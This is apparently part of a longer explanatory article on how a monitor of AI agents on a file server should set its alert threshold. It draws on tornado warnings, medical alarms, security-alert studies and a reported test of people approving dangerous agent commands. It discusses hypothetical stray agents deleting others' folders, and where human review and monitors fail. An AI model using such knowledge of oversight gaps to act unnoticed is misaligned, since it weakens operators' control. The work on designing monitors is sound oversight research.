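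Better evidence shortens the delay more than a lower threshold does. At a rate of one false alarm a day, doubling D cuts the delay from 73 minutes to 36. Lowering the threshold enough to reach 36 minutes with the original evidence would cause a false alarm about every 38 minutes.

The delay is longer when the signs of trouble are faint, because it is inversely proportional to the information in each reading (*Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods*, 2015). If a stray agent opened new folders in 25% of minutes instead of 40%, D would be about 0.007 and the delay would be more than 16 hours.

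The false alarm rate also applies to each agent separately. If 20 agents work on the server at once and each triggers one false alarm a day, the reviewer gets 20 a day. Reducing the total to one a day adds 30 minutes to the delay.

In the deletion example, the alert had to go out within 80 seconds of the first sign. Achieving an average delay of 80 seconds with one false alarm a day requires a D of about 5.5 a minute, more than 50 times what counting new folders provides. Changing the threshold can't make up that difference, so the monitor needs evidence that is nearly conclusive by itself, such as a delete command aimed at someone else's folder.

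The benefit of waiting can also be measured in precision, the share of alerts that are correct. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes a version of the problem by the mathematician Albert Shiryaev, in which the designer supplies the chance that trouble begins at any given moment. The monitor updates the probability that trouble has begun with each reading and issues an alert when that probability reaches a set level. If the level is 90%, at most 10% of alerts are false.

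For a simple estimate, suppose that 1 agent in 1,000 is harmful from the start and D is again 0.1 a minute. Reaching a 4.5% chance of harm, which was the precision at the file server's lower threshold, takes about 39 minutes of evidence. Reaching 50% takes 69 minutes, 90% takes 91 and 99% takes 115. Most of the wait is needed to overcome the low starting probability of harm. After the chance reaches 50%, another 22 minutes makes the alert fairly certain, at 90%.

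All of this assumes that the designer knows how a stray agent behaves, but nobody knows this exactly. One remedy, from *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection*, is to design for the pair of plausible behaviours, one normal and one harmful, that is hardest to tell apart. This makes D smaller and so lengthens the delay.

### When readings repeat each other

An agent doing a legitimate clean-up may open a new folder every minute for half an hour. When the readings are simply added up, 11 such minutes in a row are enough to pass the threshold for one false alarm a day. An innocent agent would almost never produce that run if its readings were independent, but a clean-up job like this produces it every time.

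The remedy is to judge each reading by how likely it is under each explanation, given the earlier readings. After ten new folders, an eleventh is likely under either explanation, so it adds almost no information. *Quickest Change Detection* shows that the delay formula then keeps much the same form, with D replaced by the long-run average information per reading. If that average were 0.02 a minute instead of 0.1, the delay for one false alarm a day would rise from 73 minutes to about six hours, and each further tenfold cut in false alarms would add nearly two hours.

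The same problem determines whether a delay timer is worth having. Consider a tank alarm that needs three high readings in a row, on a sensor that gives a false high reading 2% of the time. If the readings are independent, only 1 in 2,500 false readings will be followed immediately by two more, and the timer removes nearly all the false alarms. But if steam on the sensor gives each false reading an 80% chance of being followed by another, 64% of them will last for three readings, and the timer removes only about a third of the false alarms. In both cases, the timer delays every true alarm by at least two readings. An engineer can find out which case applies by recording how long false signals last.

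### What happened when tornado forecasters raised the threshold

American tornado warnings provide a natural experiment. After the tornadoes of spring 2011, especially the one that hit Joplin, Missouri, people called for fewer false alarms. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, examined the records from 1986 to 2016 and found an abrupt change in 2012. They infer from the results, not from any written policy, that forecasters began to require more evidence before issuing a warning.

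| | Before 2012 | From 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes warned in advance | about two-thirds | about half |
| Tornadoes first warned while on the ground | about 9% | about 12% |
| Mean lead time of advance warnings | 18.8 minutes | 15.6 minutes |
| Default length of a warning | 45 minutes | 30 minutes |
| False-alarm ratio | about 75% | just under 70% (estimate) |

The last figure is an estimate from their model, in which the detection rate changes about twice as much as the false-alarm ratio at these levels. Brooks and Correia say the records fit the model. Detection fell by about 15 percentage points, from 66% in 2008–2011 to 51% in 2013–2016, so under the model the false-alarm ratio should have fallen by seven or eight points.

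By those numbers, forecasters went from issuing about 200 false warnings for every 100 tornadoes to a little over 100, but 15 more of every 100 tornadoes arrived without advance warning. That is about six fewer false warnings for each additional tornado that arrived unannounced. By the break-even formula, the change was worthwhile only if avoiding six false warnings is worth more than one advance warning of a tornado. The estimate is crude because one warning can cover several tornadoes. It also treats all tornadoes alike, although most of the lost warnings were for weak ones.

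By Brooks and Correia's measure, forecasters could tell storms that would produce a tornado from those that would not about as well after 2012 as before. They conclude that only the threshold had changed.

The shorter default warning complicates the comparison. If a tornado forms 40 minutes after the forecaster's decision, a 45-minute warning counts as a hit with a very long lead time, while a 30-minute warning counts as a false alarm followed by a miss. Detection and lead time would therefore have fallen somewhat even if forecasters had decided at the same moment on the same evidence. Chamberlain, Flournoy and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Tornado Warning Performance during Individual Storm Life Cycles*, also attribute the lower false-alarm ratio to the shorter warnings. That is hard to follow, because a shorter warning leaves less time for a tornado to occur. Brooks and Correia consider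 the higher threshold the more important cause.

Two other findings support them. Forecasters were under no similar pressure to reduce false alarms in severe thunderstorm warnings, and those warnings hardly changed in 2012. The tornadoes were also similar in both periods, and differences in their strength explain less than a tenth of the fall in detection.

From 1986 to the early 2000s, the share of tornadoes warned in advance rose from about a quarter to about two-thirds, while the lead time of those warnings stayed the same and the false-alarm ratio slowly fell. Part of the rise came from a lower warning threshold in the late 1990s, but much of it probably came from better evidence, as a national radar network introduced that decade made dangerous storms easier to recognise.

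Evidence also improves during a storm. Chamberlain and colleagues matched 3,991 tornadoes from outbreaks between 2008 and 2014 to the storms that produced them. In storms with several tornadoes, forecasters gave advance warning of 68% of the first ones, with a median lead time of 16 minutes. For tornadoes between the first and the last, they gave advance warning of 85%, with a median lead time of 19 minutes. But the extra evidence was a tornado that had already touched down. Similarly, a monitor that waits for an agent's first harmful action will be better at predicting the second, but too late to prevent the first.

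*NWS Tornado Warnings* (Kennedy, Brooks and Correia, 2019) found that the lower detection rate and false-alarm ratio that followed the 2012 change persisted in regional records through 2017. The Weather Service still has formal targets for detection, false alarms and lead time, according to *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle* (Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway, 2024). Brooks and Correia warn against setting the detection and false-alarm targets separately, because forecasters can always improve one measure at the expense of the other.

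The average lead time also depends on how missed tornadoes are counted. The averages of 18.8 and 15.6 minutes leave out tornadoes that got no advance warning. Before October 2007, the Weather Service counted those as zero minutes. By that method, the average would have fallen from about 12 minutes to 8, a drop of a third instead of a sixth.

### Three tests from 2026

A monitor can always lengthen its lead time by alerting more often, so a lead time means little without the number of false alarms. Three studies from 2026 report both.

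Yi and Seo (2026), in *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions*, tried to predict ice on South Korean expressways from three winters of readings at 121 roadside weather stations. The table shows their results for forecasts up to six hours ahead.

| Rule | Icing detected | Median lead time | False alarms per station per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station readings, low threshold | 80% | 246 minutes | 3.57 |
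| Station readings, higher threshold | 70% | 229 minutes | 2.14 |
| Station readings, two alerts in a row | 55% | 208 minutes | 1.47 |
| Station readings plus surrounding weather | 80% | 203 minutes | 1.17 |

The two-in-a-row rule is a short delay timer. It produces well under half as many false alarms as the first rule, but it misses 45% of the icing instead of 20%. Adding data on the surrounding weather reduces false alarms further without any loss of detection, with about the same lead time as the timer. That advantage could shrink in daily use, since a separate comparison found a smaller gain when the model had only weather data from one or three hours earlier.

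Even the best rule would frustrate a road crew with false alarms. It gives 1.17 a day, and each station recorded an icing onset only about once in 14 days, so there are roughly 16 false alarms for every onset, though several may come from the same cold night.

Some of the longest lead times may also be due to chance. Yi and Seo measure lead time from the first alert before ice forms. At 3.57 false alarms a day, an average six-hour period contains almost one, so a false alarm can happen to precede icing and count as an early warning. When better data remove such alerts, the measured lead time shortens even if the model detects real danger just as early.

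Singh (2026), in *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, tested how well a model could predict events when the number of false alerts was fixed in advance. For 350 American shares, the model tried to predict, up to ten trading days ahead, the dates on which a standard statistical test begins to mark a share price as rising too fast for ordinary fluctuation. Singh chose thresholds on earlier data to allow 0.5, 1 or 2 false alerts per share per year, then applied them to later periods.

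| False alerts allowed per share per year | False alerts that occurred | Onsets detected | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 11.5% | 5.4 trading days |
| 1 | 1.03 | 24.1% | 5.9 trading days |
| 2 | 1.64 | 42.5% | 6.5 trading days |

Accepting more false alerts raised detection a great deal but lead time only a little. The detection rates were well above chance, since random alerts at the highest of these false-alert rates would catch perhaps one onset in ten. The model's lead times, however, were about the same as the average of five and a half days that would come from issuing alerts at random moments in a ten-day window.

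The second column shows that a threshold set on past data may not keep false alerts within the allowance. Singh's preferred model stayed fairly close to its allowance, but another model with an allowance of 0.5 produced 1.16 false alerts. In one of the five test periods, that model ranked the shares in roughly the wrong order, and a routine check on its input data would not have revealed the problem.

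The third test is on low blood pressure during surgery, where the time available is much shorter. Zhao (2026), in *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden*, used recordings from one hospital to predict how far and for how long a patient's pressure would fall below a set level in the next 15 minutes. The model made a new forecast every five minutes. When an alert required two high forecasts in a row, the model gave advance warning of 96 of 589 episodes (16%), with a median lead time of six minutes. Precision was 14%, and there were 0.23 false alerts per hour.

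Here the two-in-a-row rule did better than a single high forecast, which caught 11% of episodes with a precision of 8%. Zhao had chosen a separate threshold for each rule to catch as many episodes as possible within an allowance of 0.25 false alerts an hour. A rule that filters out brief spikes can probably use a lower threshold within that allowance. Part of the gain also arose because the single-forecast rule used only 0.15 of its allowance in the test.

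The forecasts were clearly better than assuming that the pressure would stay the same, but five in six episodes came without a warning. Zhao says that the results do not support a claim of reliable early warning. This is a single-author study of old recordings, and an AI coding tool helped run the experiments and draft the paper, so other studies need to confirm the exact figures.

### How a test can overstate lead time

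Hospital models can seem to give early warning when their scores are rising because of something staff have already done. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and orders a blood test at 10:00. The order goes into the patient's record, which the model uses as input, so the score rises and an alert appears at 11:00. As laboratory results come in through the day, the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at 14:00. A test that counts back from 14:00 gives the alert a lead time of three hours, although it appeared an hour after the doctor ordered the blood test.

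The best-known case is the sepsis prediction model made by Epic, a hospital records software company. Wong and colleagues tested it independently at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). The model detected a third of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were right. Its C-statistic was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

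Kamran and colleagues then examined timing in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). The model's C-statistic was 0.62 when they counted predictions made before patients met the formal definition of sepsis, but about 0.5 when they counted only those made before clinicians had begun to act on their suspicion. The model's accuracy therefore came largely from patients whom staff already suspected of having sepsis. Both studies tested the original model, which Epic has since revised.

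A monitor on the file server could get the same false credit. If a colleague notices the agent's odd behaviour and starts checking folder permissions, those checks may raise the monitor's score. To measure the lead time fairly, the tester has to record when a person first acted and ignore every alert after that.

Alerts that stay on create a similar problem. If a blood-pressure alert lasts for an hour and three episodes of low pressure occur in that time, careless scoring would count three successful warnings. Zhao credited each alert with at most one episode, and with none if the pressure was already low when the alert began. By that stricter count, about a third of the alerts were neither advance warnings nor false alarms, because they came during an episode or repeated an earlier alert.

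Treatment can also make a monitor look less accurate than it is. If an anaesthetist sees blood pressure drifting down and gives a drug in time to prevent the episode, a correct alert counts as false. Doctors were treating the patients in Zhao's recordings throughout, so some of the false alerts may have correctly predicted what would have happened without the drug.

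## Do false alarms make people respond less?

More accurate alerts save a reviewer some time. People who favour waiting think the larger benefit is that reviewers will respond better to true alerts if they see fewer false ones. Experiments in which people couldn't check alerts support this view, since many people ignored most alerts from an unreliable monitor. When checking was quick, people usually kept doing it even if nine alerts in ten were false, but it took time from their other work. Studies of nurses, doctors, air traffic controllers and people under tornado warnings have had mixed results.

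### Four reasons why responses get worse

The term "alarm fatigue" covers several processes with different causes. One is learned distrust, or the cry-wolf effect, in which a reviewer who has seen many false alerts expects the next one to be false too. If this is the cause, the proportion of false alerts should matter, rather than the number of alerts. Twenty alerts with one true alert would damage trust as much as 200 with ten.

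An overloaded reviewer has more alerts than time, and will hurry through some and leave others unopened. True alerts add to the load as much as false ones do, and the problem should disappear on days with few alerts.

After fifty prompts in a row where the right answer was "approve", a reviewer may press the button out of habit before reading the fifty-first, even if they have plenty of time and still think the monitor is useful. A prompt that looks different or needs a different answer should break the habit.

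Finally, people are poor at spotting rare events. A reviewer may read every alert and still fail to recognise the harmful command because they have seen so few. The reviewer is then as willing as ever to respond but makes more mistakes.

These causes are hard to separate at work because they usually change together. Raising the threshold on the file server cuts the alerts from 209 a day to 27 and raises precision from 4.5% to 26%. The reviewer then has less work, more reason to trust each alert, shorter runs of approvals and more practice with harmful commands. If the reviewer does better, any of these four changes could be the reason. Ndichu and colleagues suggest measuring alert fatigue in security centres by the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision and by the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift. Both measures can reveal a problem, but several causes could produce the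 same result.

### Compliance and reliance

People respond to a monitor's silence as well as to its alerts. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to act when an alert calls for it, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is no alert. A reviewer on the file server complies by opening an alert and dealing with it, and relies on the monitor by doing other work between alerts instead of reading the agents' logs.

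In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance and misses should reduce only reliance. A low threshold would then have an advantage that precision doesn't measure, because the monitor misses so little that the reviewer can safely stop watching the agents until an alert arrives.

Joachim Meyer drew this distinction from a 2001 experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*. Participants only partly adjusted to how useful the warnings were, and kept responding to useless ones until the end. The useless warnings were especially hard to ignore when they were part of the display the participants were already reading. People can therefore trust a bad monitor too much as well as too little.

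### When people cannot check an alarm

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, gave people a tracking task and paid them for tracking accurately and responding quickly to warnings. The researchers varied precision, the share of warnings that were true. People responded quickly when most warnings were true and mostly slowly when few were. In between, response times fell into two clusters, one fast and one slow. According to a later summary by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, most responses were still fast when 39% of warnings were true, but most were slow at 25%.

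The participants' slow responses look like a cry-wolf effect, and they were also sensible. Getty and colleagues found that the participants' strategies were close to the best possible for the payments on offer. Participants lost money by neglecting the tracking task, so it made sense to finish a manoeuvre before attending to a warning that was probably false. In a real control room, slow responses are dangerous if the operator's view of when a check is worthwhile differs from what is best for the plant. For example, the operator may feel the burden of each check but never have seen the accident the alarm is meant to prevent.

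In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 students did a demanding task while alarms sounded. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they answered about a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% answered all of the alarms or none.

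Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, answering all of them is right 75% of the time, while answering a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time. But if people do match, low precision could greatly reduce the number of harmful actions they stop. Suppose the reviewer on the file server opened a random share of alerts equal to their precision. At the lower threshold, the reviewer would open 4.5% of alerts and stop 0.4 of the 9.5 harmful actions the monitor detects each day. At the higher threshold, the reviewer would open 26% and stop 1.8 of the 7 detected, about four times as many even though the monitor detects fewer.

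Averages like these can hide large differences between people. In the first of four experiments in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), 56 students inspected containers and ordered supplies in a simulated chemical plant like the one in the Berlin tests of graded alerts. In every group, the monitor caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. Only the frequency of faults differed between the five groups, so the monitor's precision was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. After practising, the students saw the true figures for their monitor.

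By the second half of the test, students answered 16% of the alarms when precision was lowest, but nearly all when it was 70% or 90%. Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly every one. A company that measured only the average response rate would not know whether all its reviewers had become a little careless or half had stopped responding.

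As in the experiment by Getty and colleagues, ignoring the alarms was often sensible. Students lost as many points for a wrong repair as for a missed fault, so by the break-even formula an alarm was worth answering only if it had at least an even chance of being true. Students who ignored unreliable alarms also got more of the ordering done. On the file server, where a miss does far more harm, ignoring such alarms would be a mistake.

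### When a check is quick

Manzey and colleagues made one change in their second experiment, letting the 80 new students open a picture of the container to settle any doubt. Each check took about eight seconds, during which the students couldn't work on the orders.

Students now checked most alarms, even when only one in ten was true. Only two of the 32 students in the two groups with the least reliable alarms ignored more than half. The students as a whole ignored fewer alarms as the session went on, whereas fatigue would have made them ignore more. At 10% precision, they responded correctly to 98% of alarms, compared with 87% at 90% precision. Students with the reliable monitor often repaired a container without checking it first, and they would have done slightly better by repairing every container it flagged.

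The students got less of their other work done because of these checks. Groups with a precision of 50% or less completed about 61 orders, against 75 for comparable groups in the first experiment. False alarms now led to lost output rather than missed faults. On the file server, whoever pays the reviewer might accept that trade-off, but would have to include the lost output in C, the cost of a false alert.

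In one further experiment, each check took about 14 seconds, and the 60 students still checked most alarms at every level of precision up to 70%. In another, participants had a third task to do at the same time, and Manzey and colleagues report that the added workload did affect the result. People seem willing to put up with a tedious check, but less so when they are already busy. If so, distrust and overload strengthen each other, because low precision gives reviewers a reason to skip an alert and a full queue makes them more likely to do it.

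No experiment described here tested checks as slow and inconclusive as the 90-second reviews on the file server.

### False alarms can slow people who still respond

*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; published as a journal article in 2007) compared false alarms with misses directly. Thirty-two students kept a cursor on target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge failed, meaning it left its safe range, in 40 of the 80 trials. One group of students had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure, for a precision of 56%. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

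| Alarm | Time to respond to a true alarm | True alarms answered |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.41 seconds | 96% |
| Many false alarms | 1.69 seconds | 93% |
| Many misses | 0.37 seconds | 100% |

Students with many false alarms still responded to nearly all of the true alarms, but they took four times as long, probably because they read the gauge first. They also agreed with about a third of the false alarms. Overall, they detected failures less accurately and more slowly than students who had no alarm, even though their alarm sounded for every failure.

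False alarms also reduced reliance, which the theory had not predicted. The third group's alarm never missed anything, so its students could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But they tracked poorly even before any alarm in a trial, and Dixon and colleagues infer that they kept looking at the gauge. One explanation is that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and lead people to conclude that the whole system is bad. Another is that the students looked at the gauge in advance to prepare for the next alarm, which would have been reasonable because an alarm sounded in nine trials out of ten. Manzey and colleagues' monitor also raised many false alarms, but they found no such loss of reliance among students whose monitor rarely missed a fault.

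Wickens and Colcombe got nearly the opposite result with student pilots who watched for other aircraft while tracking a target. In their first experiment, the monitor made ten false alarms and ten misses in 80 events. In the second, with new pilots and a lower threshold, it made 16 false alarms and four misses. The pilots in the second experiment told real conflicts from harmless passes much more accurately, and their tracking error was about 11% lower. They responded roughly a second later when the tracking was easy, but not when it was hard. Wickens and Colcombe think the delay may have helped, because it gave each conflict more time to develop.

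This is good evidence that a lower threshold can help, but a weak test of the cry-wolf effect. Precision fell only from 78% to 72%, so the pilots had little new reason to distrust the alerts. The share of conflicts that the monitor missed fell from 22% to 9%, which gave them much more reason to rely on the absence of an alert. Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying the result to systems in which most alerts are false.

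### Security alerts

Most of these experiments used alarms that were right at least a quarter of the time. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) came closer to real security work. Its participants, recruited at a university in North Carolina, reviewed reports of "impossible travel", in which one user logs in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time available, and decided whether to pass each case on to a senior analyst. Half of the 50 alerts were false for 25 participants, and 43 (86%) were false for the other 26.

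| | Half of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts passed on (median) | 83% | 86% |
| True alerts passed on (mean) | 78% | 69% |
| Precision of the cases passed on (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Time per alert (mean) | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

The difference in detection was not statistically significant. That doesn't rule out a real drop, because each person in the second group saw only seven true alerts, and missing one of them lowered that person's detection rate by 14 percentage points.

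Most of the drop in precision from 80% to 33% follows from the lower base rate of true alerts, although the study interprets it as worse judgement. Suppose that participants pass on 78% of true alerts and 25% of false ones in both conditions. If 25 alerts are true and 25 are false, 76% of those passed on would be true, compared with 34% if seven are true and 43 are false. The participants' overall accuracy was also nearly identical in the two conditions, at 75% and 76%, so they seem to have been about equally good at the task.

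The effect on review time is clearer. People took 37% longer on each alert when most were false, so they were not skimming. They also got no feedback and did not know how reliable the system was, so they had little chance to learn to distrust it. The study suggests that people who saw few true alerts took longer to learn what one looked like. If reviews on the file server slowed by the same proportion, a 90-second review would take about 123 seconds, using 33 of the 50 spare seconds.

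People may miss more true cases when these are rarer still. The same study cites a 2018 finding by Sawyer and Hancock that people became worse at detecting malicious emails as these became rarer. The effect appeared when 99% of the emails were harmless. Dutt and colleagues trained people on security alerts of which either 52% or 12% were real threats, then gave everyone a set with 32%. Those who had trained with more threats detected more of them and raised fewer false alarms. Practice with true cases therefore seems to help, and the file server's 4.5% provides little of it.

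In working security centres, analysts can also change which alerts they see. Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts who deal with a stream of useless alerts by writing rules that suppress whole categories, or by reading only the alerts that the software labels severe. They can then miss an attack that triggers only the alerts they no longer read. Participants in laboratory experiments can rarely switch off the alarm, so those experiments may understate this harm.

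### Nurses and doctors

Hospitals provide the best-known evidence from real work. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours and recorded 5,070 alarms from bedside monitors. An alarm was "actionable" if it correctly described the patient's condition and warranted treatment or advice. Among clinical alarms, 87% in intensive care and 99% on ordinary wards were not actionable.

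Bonafide and colleagues measured how long nurses took to respond to alarms when nobody was in the patient's room. The more non-actionable alarms a patient had set off in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. We would expect this if nurses learned to distrust the alarms, and the result held when the researchers compared responses by the same nurse. But a slow response may reflect knowledge of the patient, since a nurse who has just visited a restless child with a loose sensor knows that the next alarm probably has the same cause. Nurses may also be busier when there are many alarms, and the researchers say that later work needs to account for workload.

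*Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital* (2017), a follow-up by the same researchers, covered 100 children and 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 were actionable. Nurses responded about twice as fast if the child had already had an alarm that needed treatment, and they answered alarms for lethal heart rhythms in little more than a minute. Evidently they were still listening and used what they knew to prioritize alarms. Response times also grew by about 15% with every hour of the shift, from roughly 6 minutes in the second hour to 14 in the eighth. Tiredness or accumulated work could explain that rise without any loss of trust in the alarms.

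Ancker and colleagues tried to separate two possible causes of alert fatigue, overload and repetition, in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (2017). They used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians, whose software warned them about drugs and reminded them of recommended care. If overload was the cause, clinicians should accept fewer alerts when they had more patients, more complicated patients or more alerts. If repetition was the cause, they should accept a new reminder less often over time.

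Clinicians with more patients did not accept fewer alerts. But each additional reminder in the same visit reduced the likelihood of acceptance by 30%, and each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient within a year reduced it by 10%. Acceptance of new reminders did not decline over time. The results suggest that clinicians accept fewer alerts when they receive too many at once and some contain nothing new. They count against the idea that people inevitably tire of an alert because they have seen it before.

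The study has a large gap, because records of acceptance can't show how many rejections were mistakes. A clinician who rejects a repeated reminder may be right to do so, since the patient may have refused the test in March and still not want it in June. Even so, the finding about repeats suggests an easy change for a monitor on AI agents, which could group alerts about the same agent and folder so that the reviewer decides once.

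### The 1,053 testers

In 2026, Anthropic directly tested how people approve agents' commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in which an agent repeatedly asked them for permission. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what.

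Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. About 17% refused it early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands and did no worse in longer sessions. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so having them review commands after the classifier would have added little protection.

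Anthropic published these figures while making auto mode the default, and it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly. Approval was also more tempting in this setting because the testers worked in a purpose-built environment with no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in it could do real harm. A developer who sees a command that would delete the company's database has more reason to stop and read. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often careful professionals catch dangerous commands on systems they are responsible for.

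Habit could explain the decline from 17% to 5%, but so could differences between the testers. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who had seen 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers, since people who read every request carefully get through fewer in an hour. Fast clickers would have missed more dangerous commands at any point in the session. The late group was also fairly small. If the refusal rate never rose above 17%, a group with a rate of 5% can have included at most about 300 testers, because a larger group would have pulled the average below 13.6%.

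Repetition within the session can explain only a small part of the failures. If all 1,053 testers had refused the command as often as those who met it early, about 179 would have refused it instead of 143, and 874 would still have approved it. Testers may have approved so often almost from the start because they brought the habit from other software, did not understand the commands, or did not care what happened in a test environment.

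The experiment did not vary the false-alarm ratio either. Claude Code's permission prompts also differ from a monitor's alerts because they appear for routine commands that nobody suspects. After 50 harmless requests, a tester had reason to expect another, had got into the habit of approving and had never practised refusing. Distrust, habit and the difficulty of spotting rare events all predict a decline in that situation. To separate these explanations, Anthropic would have had to compare sessions of equal length with different numbers of dangerous commands.

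Ordinary users approve almost every permission request from Claude Code, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents. Plans probably need correction more often than single commands do, but users can clearly say no to the agent when a request is less frequent and concerns something they have an opinion about. To get rid of the smaller requests, 62% of users have either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks.

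### Air traffic controllers

A high false-alarm ratio did not seem to harm air traffic controllers' responses in the way the laboratory studies would suggest. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records around 495 alerts that two aircraft might come too close. The alerts came from several American control centres, and the share that were false ranged from 28% to 58%.

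Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But they responded no more slowly, and the researchers found no sign that they were ignoring true alerts. The controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They could also see at a glance whether an alert needed a response, as the Berlin students could once they were able to open the picture.

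The comparison covers few centres, which differ in traffic and staff as well as in false alerts. The alerts were also far more accurate than the file server's, and even at the least accurate centre about four in ten were true. The study gives good reason to doubt that false alerts always lead to neglect, but it doesn't show what would happen at a precision of 5%.

### Tornado warnings

About three in four American tornado warnings were false before forecasters raised their threshold in 2012. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share went with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. If false alarms caused the difference, a higher threshold could save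 lives by improving how people respond to warnings, which would offset some of the harm from missed tornadoes.

The study counted casualties and did not observe what anyone did after a warning. Areas with many false alarms may have deadlier tornadoes for other reasons, such as storms that are hard to see on radar or that strike at night. The researchers adjusted for many such differences but could not assign false alarms to counties at random.

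Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people by telephone and found that in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio, fewer people said they had taken protective action after a warning. This supports Simmons and Sutter, but people's own estimates of how often warnings were false had little to do with the actual ratio in their county. If they didn't know that their warnings were false more often than other counties' warnings, it is hard to see how distrust could have changed their behaviour. They may have a vague sense of how reliable the warnings are that they can't express as a percentage, or something else about those counties may explain the result.

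*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four surveys with 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. Neither the county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people would take shelter. People thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates did not correspond to the local record. Those who believed that more of the warnings were false were somewhat more likely to say they would protect themselves. They may pay more attention to the weather, and so notice more false alarms and take warnings more seriously.

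Surveys record what people say they did or would do, which can differ from what they do during a warning. Casualty figures avoid that problem but measure the decision to take shelter only indirectly. One analysis of casualties and one survey found evidence that false tornado warnings make people respond less, but larger surveys did not. The effect could therefore be anywhere from nothing to a substantial number of deaths.

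### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement makes sense if people's response to an unreliable alert depends on how much time and effort it takes to check. Controllers check by looking at a screen they are already watching, and they show no harmful cry-wolf effect. The Berlin students consistently checked alarms even when it took 8 or 14 seconds, but ignored them when they could not check. A nurse has to walk to another room, and responds more slowly to a patient whose earlier alarms that afternoon needed no action. The effort varies more with tornado warnings, since one family can look out of the window or at a radar map on a phone, while another has to leave a mobile home and drive to a shelter.

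The studies also measured different outcomes. Getty, Dixon, Bonafide and their colleagues all found that people often respond more slowly to unreliable alerts. Fewer studies show that people who could check unreliable alerts missed more of the true ones. A delay of a second or two is harmless for a container in a factory but can matter to a driver, and a delay of half a minute would matter on the file server.

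The reviewer on the file server works under several of the conditions in which people did badly. The alerts are far less precise than in most of the experiments, 209 of them arrive each day, and checking one is slow and may not settle the matter. A designer would be unwise to assume that the reviewer will examine the last alert as carefully as the first. But the evidence doesn't show how much the reviewer's care would decline, or how much of that decline higher precision would reverse.

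An experiment could separate the effect of alert volume from the effect of precision. Researchers would randomly assign reviewers to 30 or 200 alerts a day, and to a precision of 5% or 25%, and would put the harmful commands at random positions in the queue. If reviewers with 200 alerts did badly at both levels of precision, the company would need more reviewers or fewer alerts, and better evidence would help mainly by reducing the number of alerts. If reviewers did better with higher precision at both volumes, waiting for more evidence would improve their responses. To separate distrust from lack of practice, the researchers could add harmless test cases that look harmful and tell the reviewers about each one afterwards. Reviewers who had only lacked practice should then improve, even though the monitor's real alerts would be as unreliable as before.

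## How much time does a reviewer need, and does more time help?

A reviewer who takes every alert seriously can still act too late. How much lead time they need depends on the job. Drivers usually start to brake or steer about three seconds after a warning, while doctors may need hours for a treatment to work. Extra time helps most when people have barely enough, and helps little if a true alert is stuck in a queue behind false ones.

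### Four stages of a response

To respond to an alert, a person has to notice it, understand the situation, decide what to do and then do it.

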